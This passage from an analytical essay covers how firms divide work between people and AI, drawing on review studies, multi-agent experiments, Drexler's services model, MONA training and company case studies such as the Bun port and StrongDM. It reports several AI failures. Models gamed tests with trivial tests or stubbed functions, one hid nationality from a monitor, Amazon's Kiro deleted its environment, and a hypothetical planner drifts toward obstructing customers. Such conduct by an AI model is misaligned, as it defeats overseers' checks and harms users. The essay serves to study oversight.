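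Automatic checks also change which errors are left for the reviewer. In the earlier model of review, tests that reduce the chance of an error in a code change from 30% to 10% cut the engineer's review and rework from 1.41 hours to 0.78. But the errors that get past the tests are probably the subtle ones. If the engineer finds them at half his usual speed, even his first minute of review saves less than a minute of rework. A firm that minimises human time would then drop his review, and 10% of changes would go out with an error instead of 8.25%.

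AI reviewers can comment on things that are hard to test, such as whether code will be difficult to maintain. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied what happened when open-source projects began using AI reviewers. They collected 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, covering May 2022 to February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods. The first ended when a language model began commenting on code changes, and the second ended when the project added an AI agent, which can search the rest of the project and run tools before it comments. Every project had more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each period.

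The researchers measured speed as the number of days between opening a pull request and deciding on it, per 1,000 lines of changed code.

| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Pull requests that agents reviewed in the last period | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change by the last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Early, with language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
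| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Dividing review time by lines of code makes AI look faster if it writes longer code. A two-day review of a 200-line change counts as ten days per 1,000 lines, but only five if the same change takes 400 lines. The faster reviews tended to involve larger changes. But some of the gain was probably real, because in the two groups that sped up, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents were also less likely to last more than two days.

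Quality did not improve along with speed. Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description or a long exchange of requested changes, but didn't count bugs. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of those that involved AI. Most of the difference came from how often a single reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. That sign appeared in 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of those with language models and 53% of those with agents.

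A project that runs the same AI reviewer on every change will show that sign automatically, so the figures are weak evidence that the code got worse. They do show that projects came to depend heavily on one reviewer. The researchers also caution that their results are associations and don't establish causes.

How much work people did depended on how they used the AI. When a language model commented after a person had started the review, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI. When agents started the review, or several took part, they usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote that he couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project accepted it. Leaving the inspection to agents saves time, but a person's approval adds little if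 he has looked only at the summary.

### When the reviewer shares the author's errors

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author learned from the same data. If the model is wrong about how European invoices record tax, it may write code with the same error and then judge it correct. The reviewer may also interpret an ambiguous request the same way the author did.

As a made-up example, suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and an AI reviewer misses one error in five. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's mistakes, adding reviewers soon removes nearly all errors. But if half the errors come from beliefs the author and reviewers share, no reviewer notices those errors, and about 5% of drafts still contain one however many reviewers are added.

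| AI reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if reviewers share half the author's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 6% |
| Two | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.08% | 5.04% |

In the last column, the second and third reviewers add almost nothing, although both might confidently report finding no problems. A firm has to plant errors or have people recheck a sample of the work to learn which column it is in, because it can't tell by counting approvals.

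Zhong and colleagues suggest spreading review across several agents so that a project doesn't depend on one. This helps only if the agents differ in ways that affect which errors they catch. A reviewer built on another company's model may be able to check the tax, but it can't take into account that the mailing tool sorts customers by subscription price unless somebody gives it that information. A reviewer with access to the mailing tool is more useful for finding mismatches between pieces than one with a different model.

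### AI coordinators and what they cost

A system that splits a task among other systems and combines their results is often called an orchestrator or coordinator. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared such systems with a single agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same, so a team of agents had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

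| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | None | 46.6% |
| Separate agents whose outputs are joined at the end | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate with one another | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| A coordinator with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| A coordinator with workers who also talk to one another | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, a coordinator with workers raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One worker could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. On a planning task in Minecraft, the same arrangement lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. The coordinator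 assigned separate workers to look up the recipe and check the supplies, which used up the budget on messages about things any of them could see immediately.

Simon's idea of near-decomposability predicts this pattern. Machines, like people, have trouble splitting work whose parts depend closely on one another. The software company's three pieces fall somewhere in between, since the analysis and the import repair can proceed separately but the offer depends on both.

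Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Newer models pass that level on more kinds of work, so if the threshold also applies to them, the case for splitting work among machines gets weaker. The threshold held up better than their other results in statistical checks, but it comes from six benchmarks, two of which used only 20 tasks each.

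Other comparisons with equal budgets point the same way. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested questions that require combining several facts and found that, with equal amounts of reasoning text, single agents did as well as teams or better. Tran and Kiela argue that passing a message can lose information but can't add any, so a team should have an advantage mainly when one agent can't make good use of all the information it has.

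Many reported gains from teamwork among agents come from the extra computing they do. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, including the two above. In 123 comparisons, a team of agents beat a single attempt by one model. The advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the single model could try several times and combine its answers, for instance by majority vote. In one of the audited studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five separate answers 74.7%.

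Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion among agents can't add information when they all start with the same evidence, although more computing may still help them use it. Discussion can add information when their evidence differs, so a firm has more reason to use several agents if one can read the customer database and another can read the mailing tool's settings than if they all get the same files.

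Larger teams also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents developed web applications together, each agent used the least text in teams of about eight. Above that size, both the text used per agent and the total rose as teams grew. A smaller team may still use less text in total because it has fewer agents.

For a firm, the more important comparison is between a machine coordinator and a human one. Suppose a single agent does a job for $2 and a coordinator needs 285% more computing. The extra $5.70 would buy less than six minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour. If the coordinator saves her an hour of assembling, the extra computing hardly matters. It does matter for someone who uses as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, whose $2,400 a day would grow by more than $6,800. Even then, the fall in success on tightly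 connected work could cost the firm more than the computing. On such work, the firm will often do better having one agent produce all of it and a person review it at the end.

### Drexler's model of AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the best-known case that AI can do almost everything without any system pursuing goals of its own. Drexler proposed that general intelligence could come from a large collection of services, each performing a task, rather than from the single agent with a mind and aims that people had often imagined. Some services would develop new ones when somebody needed them, and agents would be one kind of product among many. He gives translation as an example of a task that may require wide knowledge of the world but no plan to change it.

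Planning can be a service of this kind too. Drexler argues that an AI system capable of making excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. The planner would deliver a list of plans, describing the costs, benefits and risks of each, and people would choose. At the software company, it might suggest repairing the import tool, offering small businesses a cheaper subscription, or personally calling customers whose imports had failed.

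Drexler keeps fewer human steps than this example may suggest. People choose among high-level strategies and revise them as circumstances and preferences change. In biomedical research, his test case, people oversee investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where law and ethics already require it. They also guide and monitor AI research from outside the fast cycle of experiments. But he expects AI to be able to automate "a full range of technical and managerial tasks", including the coordination of research. So the software company's manager would still choose the plan, but would no longer do most of the splitting and assembling.

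He also expects machines to take over decisions in which a fraction of a second matters, such as controlling vehicles or trading. He sees little competitive pressure to give up strategy, where quality matters more than speed. Even in a hurry, he writes, somebody could scan a menu of options and choose quickly. That answers part of Gwern's argument about slow humans. But a person who picks from a menu without understanding it has what Aghion and Tirole called formal authority, while the planner has most of the real authority. Most of a firm's decisions are also neither trades nor grand strategy. For example, a firm can take longer than a second to decide which customers get a discount, but it may have hundreds of such decisions to make each week.

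Four years later, after large language models had arrived, he judged that the services model still described AI development well. He had expected specialised systems to supply the different services, but one general model turned out to be able to supply many of them. He also accepted that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build such agents even though services had made them less valuable.

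The equal-budget experiments seem to favour one agent over many services, but they don't show whether firms need agents with open-ended goals. A single agent can do a bounded task, such as producing the whole campaign for review, and a group of specialised services can run a business with nobody watching.

### Whether the combined system is still output-directed

Drexler's side of the dispute holds that the system remains output-directed even if machines plan the campaign and produce, check and assemble the pieces. On this view, the planner succeeds if it produces a good plan, the writer if it produces a good offer, and the checker if it finds the faults. A fall in cancellations doesn't count as success for any of them, and a system made of parts with limited aims need not have a larger aim.

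The opposing argument is that a system's behaviour also depends on how its parts are connected. Neither a thermometer nor a heater can keep a room at 20 degrees alone, but the two together can if the thermometer controls the heater. Similarly, a planner that monitors the cancellation rate and keeps revising its plan until the rate reaches 3% is part of a world-directed system, even if every component only produces deliverables. Drexler allows for this possibility and lists the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour among the subjects that need more study.

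Who approves the smaller goals along the way matters more than who sets the final goal. The manager sets the final goal in both of the firm's arrangements, and even an employee with wide discretion works towards a goal that somebody else chose. The planner might turn "reduce cancellations" into "reduce the number of customers who finish the cancellation form", and a person who saw only the original goal would not know about the change.

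Whether results return to the planner without going through a person matters much more. Imagine that the company's rate is 4%. The planner's first idea, an offer to small businesses, lowers it to 3.7%. A cheaper subscription brings it to 3.5%. Then the planner proposes a longer cancellation form, another system writes one with no mistakes, and a checker confirms that it works. The rate falls to 2.9%, which meets the target, so the process stops. The second side is right about this case, because the process kept trying plans until one met the target, and that plan obstructed customers even though no component had that aim.

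If the manager reads the results and approves each new plan, she can reject the longer form, but only if she judges the plan itself. If she approves whatever lowered the rate last time, the system will still drift towards the same plan, only more slowly. Keeping a person in the process is therefore not enough to keep the system output-directed.

A planner's behaviour also depends on what its training rewarded. Suppose a vendor rewards a planner in training when clients' cancellation rates fall. The planner may learn to prefer plans that cut cancellations by any means, and to describe them so that managers accept them. Drexler discusses this risk and argues that developers can optimise advice for the results expected if people follow it, without optimising it to persuade them. He also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

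Developers can divide a system into parts and still train all of them on the final result. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to jointly train the gates that decide how much work several models do on a question and which messages pass between them. The reward is for answering questions, which is fairly harmless. But if developers trained a company's planner, writers and checkers together on the company's cancellation rate, each part would no longer be judged only on its own product.

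### Training on approved steps

Developers can reward a system for steps that an overseer approves instead of for the outcome. Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the non-profit that ran the ten-minute programming experiments, argued for supervising how AI reaches a result, because people can judge the reasoning even when the outcome is distant or hard to measure. Researchers also tested feedback on individual steps in mathematics around then.

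Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Leaving aside the lower weight that training often gives to later rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to choose the action that maximises

*r*ₜ + E[*r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward for the current step and the rest is what it can expect from later ones. An early step that makes later rewards easier to get therefore pays off, even if it does so by weakening a check. MONA replaces the second part with *a*ₜ, the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

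*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ.

The system can still learn to take steps that are useful much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another for code that passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, which used the same feedback, the reward for passing did not influence how the model wrote the tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests.

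So MONA's disadvantage in this experiment was a lower score on a measure that the other system had learned to exploit. A firm that judged vendors by that measure would have bought the worse system. But Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to make systems perform worse in some other settings, because it also prevents them from learning good strategies that their overseer can't recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. In a small simulated world, they also found that a system trained on one step at a time could fail at the task altogether when the overseer's judgements were poor.

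The benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on each loan. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that using nationality improved the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor didn't notice. MONA prevented this at first. But the hidden signal came back when the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made.

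MONA doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Both experiments with language models had only two steps. In the programming experiment, the researchers had told the model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training could improve it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

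Approving steps also takes human time, but the developer spends that time during training and can spread the cost over every customer. If experts are paid $100 an hour and take 15 minutes to judge each of 20,000 steps, the judging costs $500,000, or 50 cents a job over a million jobs. Having someone at each firm judge the same steps in daily use would cost far more.

Even a planner that learned only from approved steps becomes part of a world-directed system once the company connects it to the cancellation rate and lets it revise its plans alone. Keeping the manager between the results and the next plan takes about 50 hours of her time a year if she spends an hour on each weekly revision. Daily revisions would take about 250 hours, and hourly ones would take her whole working day. The company could let the system adjust a discount between 5% and 15% without her approval and require her approval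 for any other change, such as one to the cancellation form. The system would then respond to results on its own only by changing the size of the discount.

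## What firms have done so far

Most of the evidence on how firms divide work between people and AI comes from software, because code repositories record who wrote each change and who reviewed it. One of the best-documented cases is a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the pull requests each of them merged per month, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

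### A company that doubled its pull requests

The company reached the target in April 2026, the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The announcement changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about double after nine months. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers weren't meeting the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

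Reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

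Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the reviewers' attention went.

| What people did | Before, out of 100 pull requests | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, yet nine times as many received no human review at all.

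Some of this was company policy, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that drew human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to final decision. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Average delays fell only because more of the work went through without human comments. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that overloaded reviewers will check less, and the company's reviewers did, though they may also have had less to add once an AI reviewer had commented.

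He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures would miss an outage or code that nobody can maintain two years later.

The company spent much less on AI tools than on people's time. In April 2026, it spent $856 per developer on Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request, which would pay for 19 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

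He and colleagues caution that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, and that the size of the effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. Averaged over the months after adoption, their estimates range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The first caveat matters more for a firm deciding how to organise its work, since elsewhere releases have risen far less than code. The company also suited AI unusually well, because it put no limit on spending for tools and had many new repositories, where adoption raised output by 44%. In repositories from before 2022 the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero.

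### What AI companies report about their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI say they are handing more work to AI, but the figures are their own, and both companies sell the systems they describe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and offers internal evidence instead. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. People still reviewed code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the constraint, which Anthropic described as an example of Amdahl's law.

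In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the research that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure how much staff time the company saved. If the work Claude led would otherwise have taken 26% of staff time, and supervising it took a quarter as long as doing it, the saving would be about 20%.

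OpenAI reported the same month that its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every working day of human effort. Its researchers had stopped asking one another for some kinds of help. Attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions.

Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention along the way. Calculations that count only the final review leave out this work. OpenAI later estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of this length. If the share with interventions stayed the same, agents completed fewer than 18% without human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures exclude those with an uncertain outcome.

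At OpenAI, too, people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company's coding agents can take over days of a researcher's work, but high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text they produced.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Until 2026 its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, and they repeatedly had to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many such errors. The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic owns Bun, so the Bun team's account of the port also advertises Claude, but it describes the failures in unusual detail.

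Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read the results and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. Two copies reviewed each change for faults, and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first complete draft took about two days, but none of it worked yet.

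Reviewing the end result took little human effort, mainly because Bun already had an extensive test suite. On Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests check Bun's behavior whichever language it is written in, so nobody had to write new ones. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, without a person having to judge each attempt.

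The team could also answer most questions about what the new program should do by checking the old one, and if the two behaved differently, the new one was usually wrong. The manager at the software company has no earlier version of a good retention campaign to compare with. A failed attempt at the port also wasted only computing time, because users received nothing until the team chose to release the new program.

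Sumner still confirmed that the tests were really running, checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read a lot of the new code beside the old. He couldn't have read all of it with much care. At one line per second, reading all 535,496 lines would take 149 hours, more than half of all the hours in the 11 days.

Sumner also had to correct the process. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which met the request but would have been useless. Claude had also started writing long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours, but only because someone had been watching the work.

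The tests missed at least 19 faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust removes it from the copy that users receive, so the program worked for developers who were debugging it and failed for some users. Another fault came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

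The AI usage for the port came to about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand, so the AI cost about $55,000 for each engineer-year of work. But he also writes that the team would never have spent a year on it. The port is therefore better evidence that AI lets firms do some projects they would otherwise have shelved than that it saved Bun three salaries.

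### Teams that stopped reading the code

A team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access a company's systems, bars people from writing or reviewing code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Willison (2026), a programmer who saw a demonstration, connects this approach with what Dan Shapiro calls the Dark Factory, after factories that need no lights because only robots work there.

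The team replaced reading the code with specifications and scenarios. A scenario describes something a user should be able to do from start to finish. The team keeps scenarios away from the agents that write the code, because agents had learned to cheat on narrow tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true". It also built imitations of outside services such as Slack, so agents could run scenarios thousands of times without touching a real account. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, people design the specifications, choose the scenarios and watch the scores.

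People have moved from judging each change to deciding in advance what would count as a good product. This takes less work if firms can use the same scenarios to judge hundreds of later changes, but it leaves them exposed to problems nobody thought to put in a scenario. For example, a careful engineer might notice a security weakness while reading code for another reason, but scenarios won't reveal it unless a person or an agent goes looking for it.

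The approach also uses a great deal of AI. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve. That is $250,000 over 250 working days, about what another engineer might cost. At that rate, a firm saves money only if each remaining engineer gets at least twice as much done. His account is good evidence that a team can work this way, but it comes from the people who built the system, so it is weak evidence that other teams should adopt it.

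Stanford Law School finds it significant that a security software company made this choice, and argues that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If faulty code leaks a customer's data, no engineer will have read and approved that code. Even the people who wrote the scenarios, the obvious ones to ask, may never have seen the part that failed.

Other teams have kept human reviewers but reduced the time spent waiting for them. Google Cloud published an account of a team spread across time zones whose reviewers can approve a change on the condition that it later passes its tests, so its author no longer waits 12 hours for the reviewer to wake up. Reviewers also get an AI-written summary of what each change does and might break, and they have stopped commenting on the style of disposable code.

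The same team found that faster development left bugs per line of code unchanged. Suppose the team's code used to contain ten bugs a month and reviewers caught eight. If the team now writes three times as much code, it will contain 30 bugs, and reviewers who catch the same share will miss six. To still miss only two, they would have to catch 28 of the 30, or 93%, while reading three times as much code.

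### Research with no test at the end

Scenarios and test suites work when somebody can define success beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that had no such definition. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. The agent had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the original authors then graded its work.

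The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge an answer unlike their own too harshly. Newer models might also do better. Still, the pattern fits the one at OpenAI, where people choose the questions and judge the results. Checking also took expert time that the port of Bun avoided, because a program could detect that Bun's code had failed, but only an expert could tell that a week of competent engineering had made no progress.

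### Firms that put people back

Few companies have publicly confirmed that they restored a human check after removing one, though Amazon comes close. In December 2025, a service its cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, but confirmed that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

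Having a second person check work only at the point where a mistake would reach customers costs less than having someone read everything an agent does. The undo period that Railway extended after the PocketOS deletion also costs less.

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human customer service agents. In 2025 it started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant for most conversations. Letting customers switch to a person takes far less human time than having people approve every reply.

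### Breast screening in Sweden

Unlike the software cases, medicine has a large randomised trial. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial assigned nearly 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The investigators published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and *The Lancet* in 2026.

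| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women with a false alarm | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The last row, which covers cancers that appeared between screenings, is the best check on what they missed, because those cancers may have been visible on the scan. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that dropping the second reading did harm.

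The clinics dropped a human reading only where the AI system rated the risk as low, and at least one radiologist still read every woman's scans. This resembles the threshold rule in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, except that scans below the threshold still got one human reading. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

Finding this out also took years and over 100,000 patients. Screening suits such a test because the question is the same for each woman and the correct answer is usually known within a couple of years.

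### How common this is

Some employers now require staff to use AI. He et al. mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools. They also cite a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. Developers who use AI daily may still read every line it writes, so the survey is weak evidence of how much they delegate.

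McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be paying for agents before they have rearranged the work around them, as with the developers who needed nine months to double their output. The gains could also be held up by steps that people still do, or be too small to detect. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and a firm that is "scaling agents" may still have people approve everything the agents produce.

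### Larger deliverables or whole goals

In nearly all these cases, the deliverables are larger or each one gets less checking. The port of Bun is the largest, with half a million lines that one person accepted or rejected as a whole. OpenAI's agents work on tasks that take several hours, but people choose the tasks and often step in. The customer-support company still has separate pull requests, though software now reviews many of them. In the Swedish trial, the AI system produced a score and marks on an image, and a radiologist made the decision.

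StrongDM's team is harder to classify. Its agents keep revising until the scenarios pass, but the scenarios run against imitations, so failed attempts don't affect customers. If people check the scores before deciding whether to release the product, they are judging a deliverable without reading it, but if a good score releases it automatically, nobody judges it before it takes effect.

Klarna's assistant already acts without prior review, because customers read its answers immediately, but its goal is only to settle one customer's request within limits the company sets. The research Claude leads at Anthropic may involve more discretion than any of the other examples, but people supervise it. None of these firms has given an AI system an open-ended business goal, such as reducing cancellations, and let it choose and carry out the steps on its own.
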